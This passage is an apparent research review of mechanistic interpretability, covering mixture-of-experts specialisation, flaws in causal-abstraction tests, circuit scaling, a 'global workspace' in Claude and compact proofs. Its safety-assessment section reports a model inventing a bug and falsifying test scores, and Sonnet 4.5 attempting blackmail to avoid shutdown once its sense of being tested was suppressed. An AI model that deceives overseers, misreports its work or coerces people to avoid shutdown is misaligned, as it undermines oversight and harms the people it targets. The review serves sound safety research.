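Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 experts in the model OLMoE on new sentences written to fit the experts' descriptions. For example, an expert for common phrases should promote "room" after "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so ranking in the top eight mostly shows that the router selected that expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the tested expert unused in about 80% of cases, but a randomly selected expert would be unused 87.5% of the time. The researchers estimated contributions without removing any experts, so the evidence that the experts cause these predictions is incomplete.

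In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion, that a typical expert seems to have several unrelated jobs. They found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled one narrow subject, all its features should fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 expected by chance. A broad subject such as medicine could cover several clusters, but 11 is fairly close to the number expected by chance.

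Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. Second, developers train routers to use all experts about equally often, so if each batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread the tokens of one topic over many experts.

The studies had a model in common, so a difference between models can't fully explain their disagreement. But Herbst and colleagues described what an expert does when its contribution is largest, while Lasy and colleagues examined everything that makes the router choose it. An expert could have one prominent function and many weaker ones. A short label would then be useful for finding the expert but a poor basis for predicting the effect of removing it.

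Other studies support this caution. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that a small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing weight in three models, whatever the subject of the question. These experts seemed to handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used ones handled subject knowledge. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that routing depends on how the model arranges its internal states, which needn't match human categories unless training explicitly encourages a match. However, *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites work in which switching off selected experts reliably changed a model's behaviour. This shows that some experts have important effects, but not that each has only one function.

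### The case for designing interpretability in

The main argument for training networks to be interpretable is that methods applied afterwards can introduce their own errors. A transcoder, for example, may compute its output differently from the MLP block it replaces. In a weight-sparse model, researchers can trace a circuit through the model's actual weights instead of through a substitute.

The main objection is that nobody will use the resulting models if they are much weaker or more expensive. This objection is convincing for weight-sparse transformers. Better training methods and software could reduce the cost, but Gao and colleagues expect that such models will never come close to the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't propose them as replacements for the most capable models. They add that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, so even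 an efficient sparse model might be hard to understand.

The objection is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which developers already use for their efficiency. Herbst and colleagues found that models using a smaller share of their experts for each token tended to have clearer neurons and expert labels. They hope the trend towards sparser routing will make models easier to interpret as a side effect. But their neuron comparison favours these models, because it selects the best expert in the best layer for each concept and considers only tokens that the router sent to that expert. They also did not test the largest models. Lasy and colleagues' results suggest that sparse routing alone will not give each expert a single function.

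A more realistic aim may be to design in only the functions that matter most. Gradient routing could isolate a dangerous subject that developers can identify in the training data. For a model that already exists, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take far less computation than explaining the whole model, but developers would need to know in advance which inputs to include.

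## Groups that pass the tests and still mislead

Researchers use much the same intervention tests for functional units they find in an already trained network and for units they train a network to contain. A description of a unit can pass these tests and still be wrong, sometimes because of how the researchers located the unit and sometimes because of what the tests leave out.

### Maps that do the computation themselves

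When distributed alignment search (DAS) matches a network's activations to the variables of a high-level model, it allows only rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and a network might encode some variables in a more complicated way, so it seems reasonable to allow any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this would make the test meaningless. Under five assumptions, a map exists that perfectly aligns any network with any algorithm for the same task:

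- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The network that adds a, b and c shows how the proof works. Suppose it has memorised every answer and never computes P = a + b. Its activations on (1, 2, 3) differ from those on any other input, so a map can translate them into "P = 3" plus a leftover part that identifies the input. Now a researcher changes P to 9. No input produces P = 9 together with the leftover part for (1, 2, 3), so the map can translate this combination back into any unused pattern of activations, including one that makes the later layers output 12. The swap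 then succeeds, but only because the map added 9 and 3.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used the same pair-matching task as Geiger and colleagues and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of map: selecting neurons, rotating the activations as in DAS, and a flexible non-linear map made from a second, reversible neural network. Selecting neurons generally worked worst. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer present in a usable form. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% even in a network with random weights.

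The researchers also trained networks to use a specific algorithm. One network had to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" by working out the two "and"s first. Computing "B and (A or C)" gives the same answers through different intermediate steps. With rotations, the algorithm the network had learned scored nearly perfectly and the other scored about 75%. With the non-linear map, this difference almost disappeared, so the test could no longer show which algorithm the network had learned.

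Language models gave similar results. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, yet a non-linear map could align them with an algorithm for the task. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size tested, even though these models don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a large enough non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Rotations scored close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

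#### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. The lack of examples in language models is only weak support for the restriction, since researchers who search with linear maps are unlikely to find non-linear variables. Sutter and colleagues also found that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these maps may partly learn the task.

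Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. In the main language model experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It remained perfect on the trained model, where a linear map still did reasonably well. This remedy is the most convincing because it distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, without assuming how the model encodes information.

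Researchers could also consider the map's complexity. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, smaller and smaller maps were enough for a perfect score, so the map's size was informative even when the score was not. But researchers have no agreed way to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complex map. They never settled the same problem for probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations.

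### Several descriptions that fit equally well

Even with a simple map, more than one description may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for every explanation of networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. For instance, "A or B, but not both" means the same as "A without B, or B without A".

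The researchers looked for circuits that could compute XOR on their own and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to assign logical operations to its neurons that were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

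The circuit count exaggerates the problem, because two circuits that differ by a single unnecessary connection count as two. The finding that two different algorithms both passed every swap is harder to dismiss.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

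It is less clear how common this is in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs for the same task produced circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different reasonable choices of analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the groups of neurons it examines in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so whether a group is the only explanation may depend on the prompt.

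#### When two descriptions are equivalent

Two descriptions may differ only in unimportant ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its test, Congruity, estimates whether two networks share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to specify the interpretation.

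The test starts by altering parts of each network that don't matter for the task, which produces variants that should still work in the same way. It then checks whether the first network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, and does the same for the second network. If s is the number of times a network was closer to its own variant over n rounds, then

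congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks work differently, each should always be closer to its own variant, so s is 2n and the score is 0. If they work the same way, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1.

Sun and Toneva, who developed the test, tried it on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm. It also reflected how closely the algorithms were related, averaging 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

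On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. If the result holds more generally, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But they would still have to find the circuits in both models, because they first need to know which parts of each model don't matter. Congruity also depends on the same assumption as DAS, because it compares representations using linear maps.

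#### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. A description of a network could similarly be useful without being the only correct one, as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to remove or monitor a behaviour. As with GPT-2's backup heads, deleting one mechanism may leave another that does the same job. Two descriptions that match on every tested input may also differ on new ones. Explanations that pass the tests can therefore differ in some details, but they should all match on whatever the researcher plans to rely on. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in the experiments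 by Méloux and colleagues.

### Interventions that create an effect

A linear map can also mislead, even when it makes the network give exactly the predicted answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that swapping part of an activation vector can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

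h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ passes information from the input to the output. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Now swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead. The source input makes h₁ 4 higher than the base input does and leaves h₂ the same, so the swap splits the difference and adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap also gives exactly the expected output, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes anything to it when the network runs normally.

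#### The illusion in GPT-2

MLP blocks can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search one MLP block, and the residual stream just after it, for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. That MLP block contributes little to the known circuit.

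The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name (100% would eliminate it) and how often the model switched to the wrong name. The "disconnected part" is the part of a direction that the MLP block's output matrix, or the corresponding matrix for the residual stream, would cancel out.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
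| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference for the right name. The residual stream direction kept much more of its effect. Makelov and colleagues think the same illusion explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights that don't seem to store it.

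#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that DAS found nothing if its direction switches only 4% of answers, since it reached about 85% in their own work on another task. They also object to measuring the fall in preference, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50% even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference halfway can matter without changing the answer by itself.

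The fact-editing experiment has a clearer weakness because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The direction could learn just to produce the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it would reject even h₃ in the three-unit network. By their calculation, the output would rise to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they use a vector shorter than length 1, and a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector gives an output of 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles.

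The two research groups agree more about GPT-2 than their wording suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the interchange intervention accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, which supports the original conclusion about where the model represents the position.

#### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general explanation. If researchers divide an activation vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. In the three-unit network, swapping the whole vector raises the output by 4. Swapping h₃ alone also raises it by 4, and so does swapping along the misleading direction. Swapping along the remaining perpendicular direction, h₁ minus h₂, must therefore lower it by 4. In normal operation, this direction's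 effect exactly cancels that of the misleading direction.

Swapping part of a model's state has a larger effect than swapping the whole state whenever the rest has the opposite effect. DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In a small Qwen model given a film review, DAS found a direction just before the output that, when swapped, changed the answer three times as much as swapping the whole state did. Across 14 models, changing only the objective, to target the effect of swapping the whole input, removed most of the excess.

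Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS swaps with whole-state swaps at 18,221 places in six small models, each place being a region of the sentence at one layer. The DAS swap had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, it had an effect where the whole-state swap had no detectable one, though most of these effects were small. Much of the excess effect came from changes in attention, since keeping later attention patterns fixed removed 58% of it.

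These results change how to interpret the CausalGym benchmark, on which DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. The benchmark also has control tasks with arbitrary labels. After subtracting the scores on these, DAS did better than whole-state swapping on the typical task in only the two smallest of the nine models.

Comparing a subspace swap with a whole-state swap is most useful when the expected answer is the source's answer. If a subspace is meant to carry a + b, swapping the whole state would also copy c from the source, giving 15 in the earlier example instead of 12. A good subspace should outperform the whole state in that case, so its advantage would not be a sign of an illusion.

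### Many small rules under one label

A circuit may contain everything a task needs without being a single functional unit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a circuit for simple arithmetic in Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness of 96%. In the middle and late layers, where the answer emerges, keeping about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) was enough for the model to answer correctly.

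Most of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to one of the two starting numbers and pass information to later layers. The top answer is 158 because the neurons each add a little to its score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers. They report similar results for three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

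About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, so "arithmetic" would be a poor label for the whole collection. The researchers matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic, but they accepted a match if more than 60% of the prompts overlapped, so a neuron could depart from its assigned rule fairly often.

The 28 neurons that add in a closely related Llama model may contradict this account, because they work across several tasks, as a reusable adding unit would. But each neuron responds to a periodic pattern in the sum, so it could also count as a heuristic. Earlier work had found such periodic signals in fine-tuned models, and Nikankin and colleagues regard them as part of a more complex mechanism.

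The studies also cover different amounts of the computation. The 28 neurons are in one layer, while the bag of heuristics spans 16 layers and includes the neurons that produce the final answer. The model may therefore have a compact adding unit followed by a looser collection of neurons that turns the sum into a token. Researchers could test this by swapping the sum in the layer with the 28 neurons and checking whether later heuristic neurons respond to the new sum. Until someone runs this test, "adds two numbers" is a reasonable label for the 28 neurons but not for the full circuit.

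### Labels that fit only the examples

A label based on the texts that most strongly activate a neuron may depend on where those texts come from. Makelov and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which different datasets suggested conflicting meanings. Labels also lead to errors within a single test. In one by Patel and colleagues, where half of the texts activated the group, both automatic and human labels had error rates of 17–18%.

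Error rates from balanced tests like this can make a label look more useful than it is. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy at telling texts that activate a neuron from random ones. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of text, and the neuron is active on 1 in 1,000 texts. Out of 100,000 texts, the judge would identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but would also select 4,995 that don't, so about 98% of its positive predictions would be wrong.

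A label can also describe a neuron's activity accurately and still be wrong about its function. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Some neurons' activity closely tracked a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used that concept.

### Checks for each failure

The check proposed by Tanyel and Ayvaz needs very little computation, at most five runs of the model per pair of inputs and no further training. Repeating a search on an untrained network takes more computation. A low score there shows that the method doesn't succeed on just any network, but it doesn't show that the trained network uses a particular location, so a researcher who relies on a learned direction should do both checks.

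| Possible failure | Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The map does the computation | Repeat the search on an untrained network and test the map on new names or topics | The untrained network scores well, or the score collapses on new inputs |
| Other descriptions fit equally well | Repeat the search with different prompts, starting points and ablation methods | The resulting descriptions disagree about what will happen after an intervention |
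| The swap creates the effect | Swap the whole activation vector at the same place | The learned direction has an effect but the whole vector has none, when both should produce the source's answer |
| One label covers many small rules | Remove members separately and measure errors on different kinds of input | Each removal affects different inputs, in ways the label doesn't predict |
| The label fits only the examples | Test it on similar texts that should not activate the group and on another dataset, then intervene | The label predicts activity where there is none, or the activity has no effect |

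## From explained prompts to whole large models

Jenner distinguishes two ways to simplify a network that is too large to understand completely. A researcher can explain one part fully and ignore the rest, like reading one chapter of a book, or describe the whole network roughly and leave out the details, like reading a summary.

Mathematically, the part is a subset and the rough description is a quotient, the set you get by treating some members of the original set as the same. For the numbers from 1 to 100, the numbers from 1 to 10 are a subset, while "odd" and "even" form a quotient. With a full account of a part, we can predict the network's exact output on a few kinds of input, while a rough account of the whole might let us predict only the output's topic or language, but for almost any input.

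Most results so far are of the first kind. Wang and colleagues' 26 attention heads complete one type of sentence, and Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons add numbers. A supernode merges features, as a quotient does, but only features active on one prompt. Shilov and colleagues found neuron groups across millions of prompts, and these groups passed their tests on 10.3% of new prompts. But even these groups are a large collection of separate parts, with no account of how they work together.

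Filan and colleagues' clusters, Yu and colleagues' modules and Han and colleagues' four areas of reasoning are closer to quotients. They cover much more of a network or its abilities but reveal little about what passes between the parts. Renormalisation might provide a rough description with guarantees, but nobody has yet produced one for a language model.

Jenner expects mapping a network's modules and studying a few neurons closely to help each other. A map would let researchers divide up the work and choose which parts to study closely, and the close study could show that the map is wrong. The alternative is to combine many explained parts into a description of the whole network. Collecting the parts is now cheap, at about 5 cents to annotate a small attribution graph, but nobody has shown that large numbers of explanations can be combined this way.

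### How grouping could save work

Suppose a network has a million components and a researcher wants to know how each one affects every other. There are about a trillion ordered pairs to study. If the components fall into a thousand groups of a thousand, the task is much smaller.

| What the researcher examines | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|
| Every pair of components | about 1 trillion |
| Pairs of components in the same group | about 1 billion |
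| Pairs of groups | about 1 million |

Grouping cuts the total number of pairs by a factor of a thousand. Someone who needs only the rough picture can stop after examining the million pairs of groups, and looking inside one group adds about another million. Adding more levels reduces the total further. With a hundred large groups, each made of a hundred small groups of a hundred components, the total is about 100 million pairs.

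Nearly all of this saving depends on the assumption that a group affects the others only through a few simple quantities, such as its total activity, and that the details of its members don't matter outside it. Of the original trillion pairs, 999 billion join components in different groups. The grouped description replaces these with a million pairs of groups, so each pair of groups stands for about a million pairs of components.

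In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon called systems with roughly this property nearly decomposable. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat evens out quickly within each room but passes slowly between rooms, so after a while, a single temperature per room is enough to predict how heat flows through the building.

A neural network doesn't have to work like this. Suppose a researcher summarises two neurons by the sum of their activations. The patterns (5, 0) and (0, 5) then have the same summary. But if a later neuron responds to the difference between the two activations, it receives 5 in one case and −5 in the other, so the researcher can't predict its response from the sum. The researcher can add the difference as a second summary, but the group then has as many summaries as members, so grouping them hasn't simplified the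 description. In a group of a thousand, each later component that reads a new combination of members may require another summary.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how far a small model, with 33 million parameters, that writes children's stories departs from this ideal. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. Several features usually contribute to an MLP neuron's input at once. Because the neuron is nonlinear, its response to all of them together can differ from the sum of its responses to each one. A researcher could ignore the other features if one supplied nearly all of the input, but the largest supplied only 30% on average.

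The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the smaller contributions. This raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error. But when the researchers put the 80% crosscoder's reconstruction of the middle layer back into the model, it preserved only half as much of the model's performance as the ordinary crosscoder's did. So the amount of interaction depends partly on how researchers choose the features, but reducing it a lot makes the description less faithful.

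They also used the interactions in one layer to sort 1,536 features into 73 groups. Given descriptions of some of a group's members, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Features that interact strongly therefore tend to have related meanings, but the result doesn't show that the groups affect one another only through simple summaries.

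### Hierarchical attribution graph decomposition

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, used groups to search for circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They train transcoders and build an attribution graph. Spectral clustering then merges the graph's nodes into supernodes, and merges those into larger ones over several levels. A graph neural network (a network that takes graphs as input) starts at the coarsest level and predicts which supernodes belong to the circuit, and the search expands only those. They then ablate the selected features and drop any whose ablation makes no difference.

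They tested the method in nine models on tasks that included modular arithmetic, common-sense questions and factual recall. The table shows some of the results for modular arithmetic. ACDC is an older automatic method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter.

| Model | Method | Nodes in circuit | Share of accuracy kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Exhaustive search | 47 | 98% | 4 hours |
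| GPT-2 Small | ACDC | 52 | 95% | 39 minutes |
| GPT-2 Small | Hierarchical | 49 | 97% | 3 minutes |
| GPT-2 Medium | ACDC | 78 | 91% | 2.4 hours |
| GPT-2 Medium | Hierarchical | 71 | 94% | 7 minutes |
| Llama 70B | Hierarchical | 347 | 82% | 7.9 hours |

The main claim is that the search takes a number of steps proportional to n² log n for a graph of n nodes, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every possible circuit. But practical methods such as ACDC don't try every circuit, so this is a weak baseline. The theorem also limits only the number of steps and doesn't show that the search finds the best circuit. The exhaustive search in the table can't have tried every subset of GPT-2's features. Just 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second, so the exhaustive search must have covered a much smaller set of candidates.

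On the two GPT-2 models, the method was 13 and 21 times faster than ACDC. ACDC ran out of memory on the next model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, so there is no comparison for the largest models. Attribution patching would have been a natural choice for one, since Mueller and colleagues ran it on a model with 8 billion parameters. Uddin and colleagues describe attribution patching as faster than their method, though the circuits it found kept less of the accuracy.

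The best evidence about the groups comes from running the method without them. The results are in a column headed "time", but they fit the accompanying text only if they are speeds. If so, the search ran at 0.3 times its normal speed without the hierarchy, which means grouping made it about three times faster. That is useful, but far less than the difference between n² log n and 2ⁿ.

The circuits also become less faithful as models grow. Uddin and colleagues count a circuit as sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the model's accuracy. By this standard, the modular arithmetic circuits fail in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and in Llama 7B and 70B, as do all the published circuits for natural language. The method leaves out attention heads, and its transcoders leave 15–20% of the variation in activations unexplained. The researchers also doubt that anyone could understand a circuit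 with 347 nodes and 8,923 connections.

Even if all of this improved, the result would still be a list of individual features for one task, because the supernodes only guide the search. Using groups this way is reasonable, but it doesn't give a rough description of a 70-billion-parameter model.

### A shared workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published a claim much closer to a description of a whole model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Claude keeps a small set of concepts in a shared format that many parts of the model can read. It compares this set to the global workspace that some neuroscientists think makes information available across the brain. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on two other Claude models.

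To find these concepts, the researchers ask which internal directions make the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer i, they compute

Jᵢ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the residual stream at layer i, and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying Jᵢ by the matrix that converts the final state into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's effect on one prompt.

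At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream, and they carry meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. The J-space is the set of states that a few of these directions can produce. It is a functional unit made of directions, and its stated function is to hold concepts for reporting and reasoning.

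The evidence comes from swapping concepts. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became "6", although neither animal appears in the prompt. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate concept also took effect in earlier layers than the answer did, which makes it unlikely that the "ant" direction just contained some of the direction for "6".

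Another experiment tested whether this small part of the state matters more than the rest. The researchers estimated each intermediate concept's direction without the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, although it made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the outside part worked in 28% of cases. That rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

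The J-space does not control everything. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |

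Removing the ten most active directions at each token was similarly selective. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed at nearly all two-step reasoning in the strongest version of the test.

A shared store like this could provide the simple summaries that grouping needs. If separate modules exchanged information only through the J-space, a researcher could describe each module by what it reads from the J-space and writes to it. But Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of such modules, and the Spanish passage shows that information outside the J-space also influences the output. They have therefore described one large unit and left most of the model's computation unlabelled.

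Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own, because its directions run through the same neurons as everything else, so nobody could isolate it by listing its components. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B but is not convinced of all the finer details. Nanda also notes that the lens finds variables but not the algorithms that compute them. For example, it can show that Claude has represented "spider" but reveals little about how Claude worked that out.

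#### Use in safety assessments

Researchers have applied the lens to safety tests of released models. In one transcript from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model searched some code for a bug, found none and invented one. "Panic" and then "fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another transcript, the model edited a file of test scores to make a system look better, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false numbers.

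Gurnee and colleagues also tested a group of directions as one unit. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers collected 28 tokens that suggest the model has recognised a test, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and removed their directions. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 responses to 13.

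This result suggests that some of Claude's good behaviour in the test depended on recognising that it was a test. Nanda is more cautious about this experiment, because removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda expects the lens to be good for suggesting hypotheses during an audit but less reliable for confirming them.

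### Shorter proofs as a measure of understanding

A rough description of a model should save work, and one way to measure how much is to use the description in a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP block. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The goal was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves such a bound without any understanding of how the model works. A good explanation should give a similar guarantee with far less computation.

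The researchers found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The researchers used different amounts of this knowledge to build 102 kinds of proof and applied each to 151 trained models. The table gives average results for three kinds of proof.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
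|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the model's parts combine | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof saves computation by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the model's structure guarantees that it will output 50 for (10, 20, 50, 30) if it does so for (10, 10, 50, 30), (20, 20, 50, 30) and a few similar inputs. The third proof also treats many of the smaller numbers as one group and assumes that the model always receives the worst member of the group. This saves more computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

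As in adversarial ablation, the proof has to assume the worst about any part of the model that the explanation leaves out, so an inaccurate explanation weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues confirmed this by comparing proofs of the same length, which tended to give tighter guarantees for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of explanations found by any method.

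The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a description divides a model into 1,000 groups, and each group's contribution to the output may be off by 1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 32. But a proof that doesn't use any information about how the errors are related has to allow for a total of 1,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. A grouped description might therefore predict a large model's output well without leading to a short proof.

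Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proves how an MLP block contributes to modular addition, which earlier explanations had left open. The study of crosscoder features began as an attempt to build such proofs automatically, and the study's measure of interaction is one of the error terms in the proof. The procedure can give a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP block, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, even one with only 33 million parameters.

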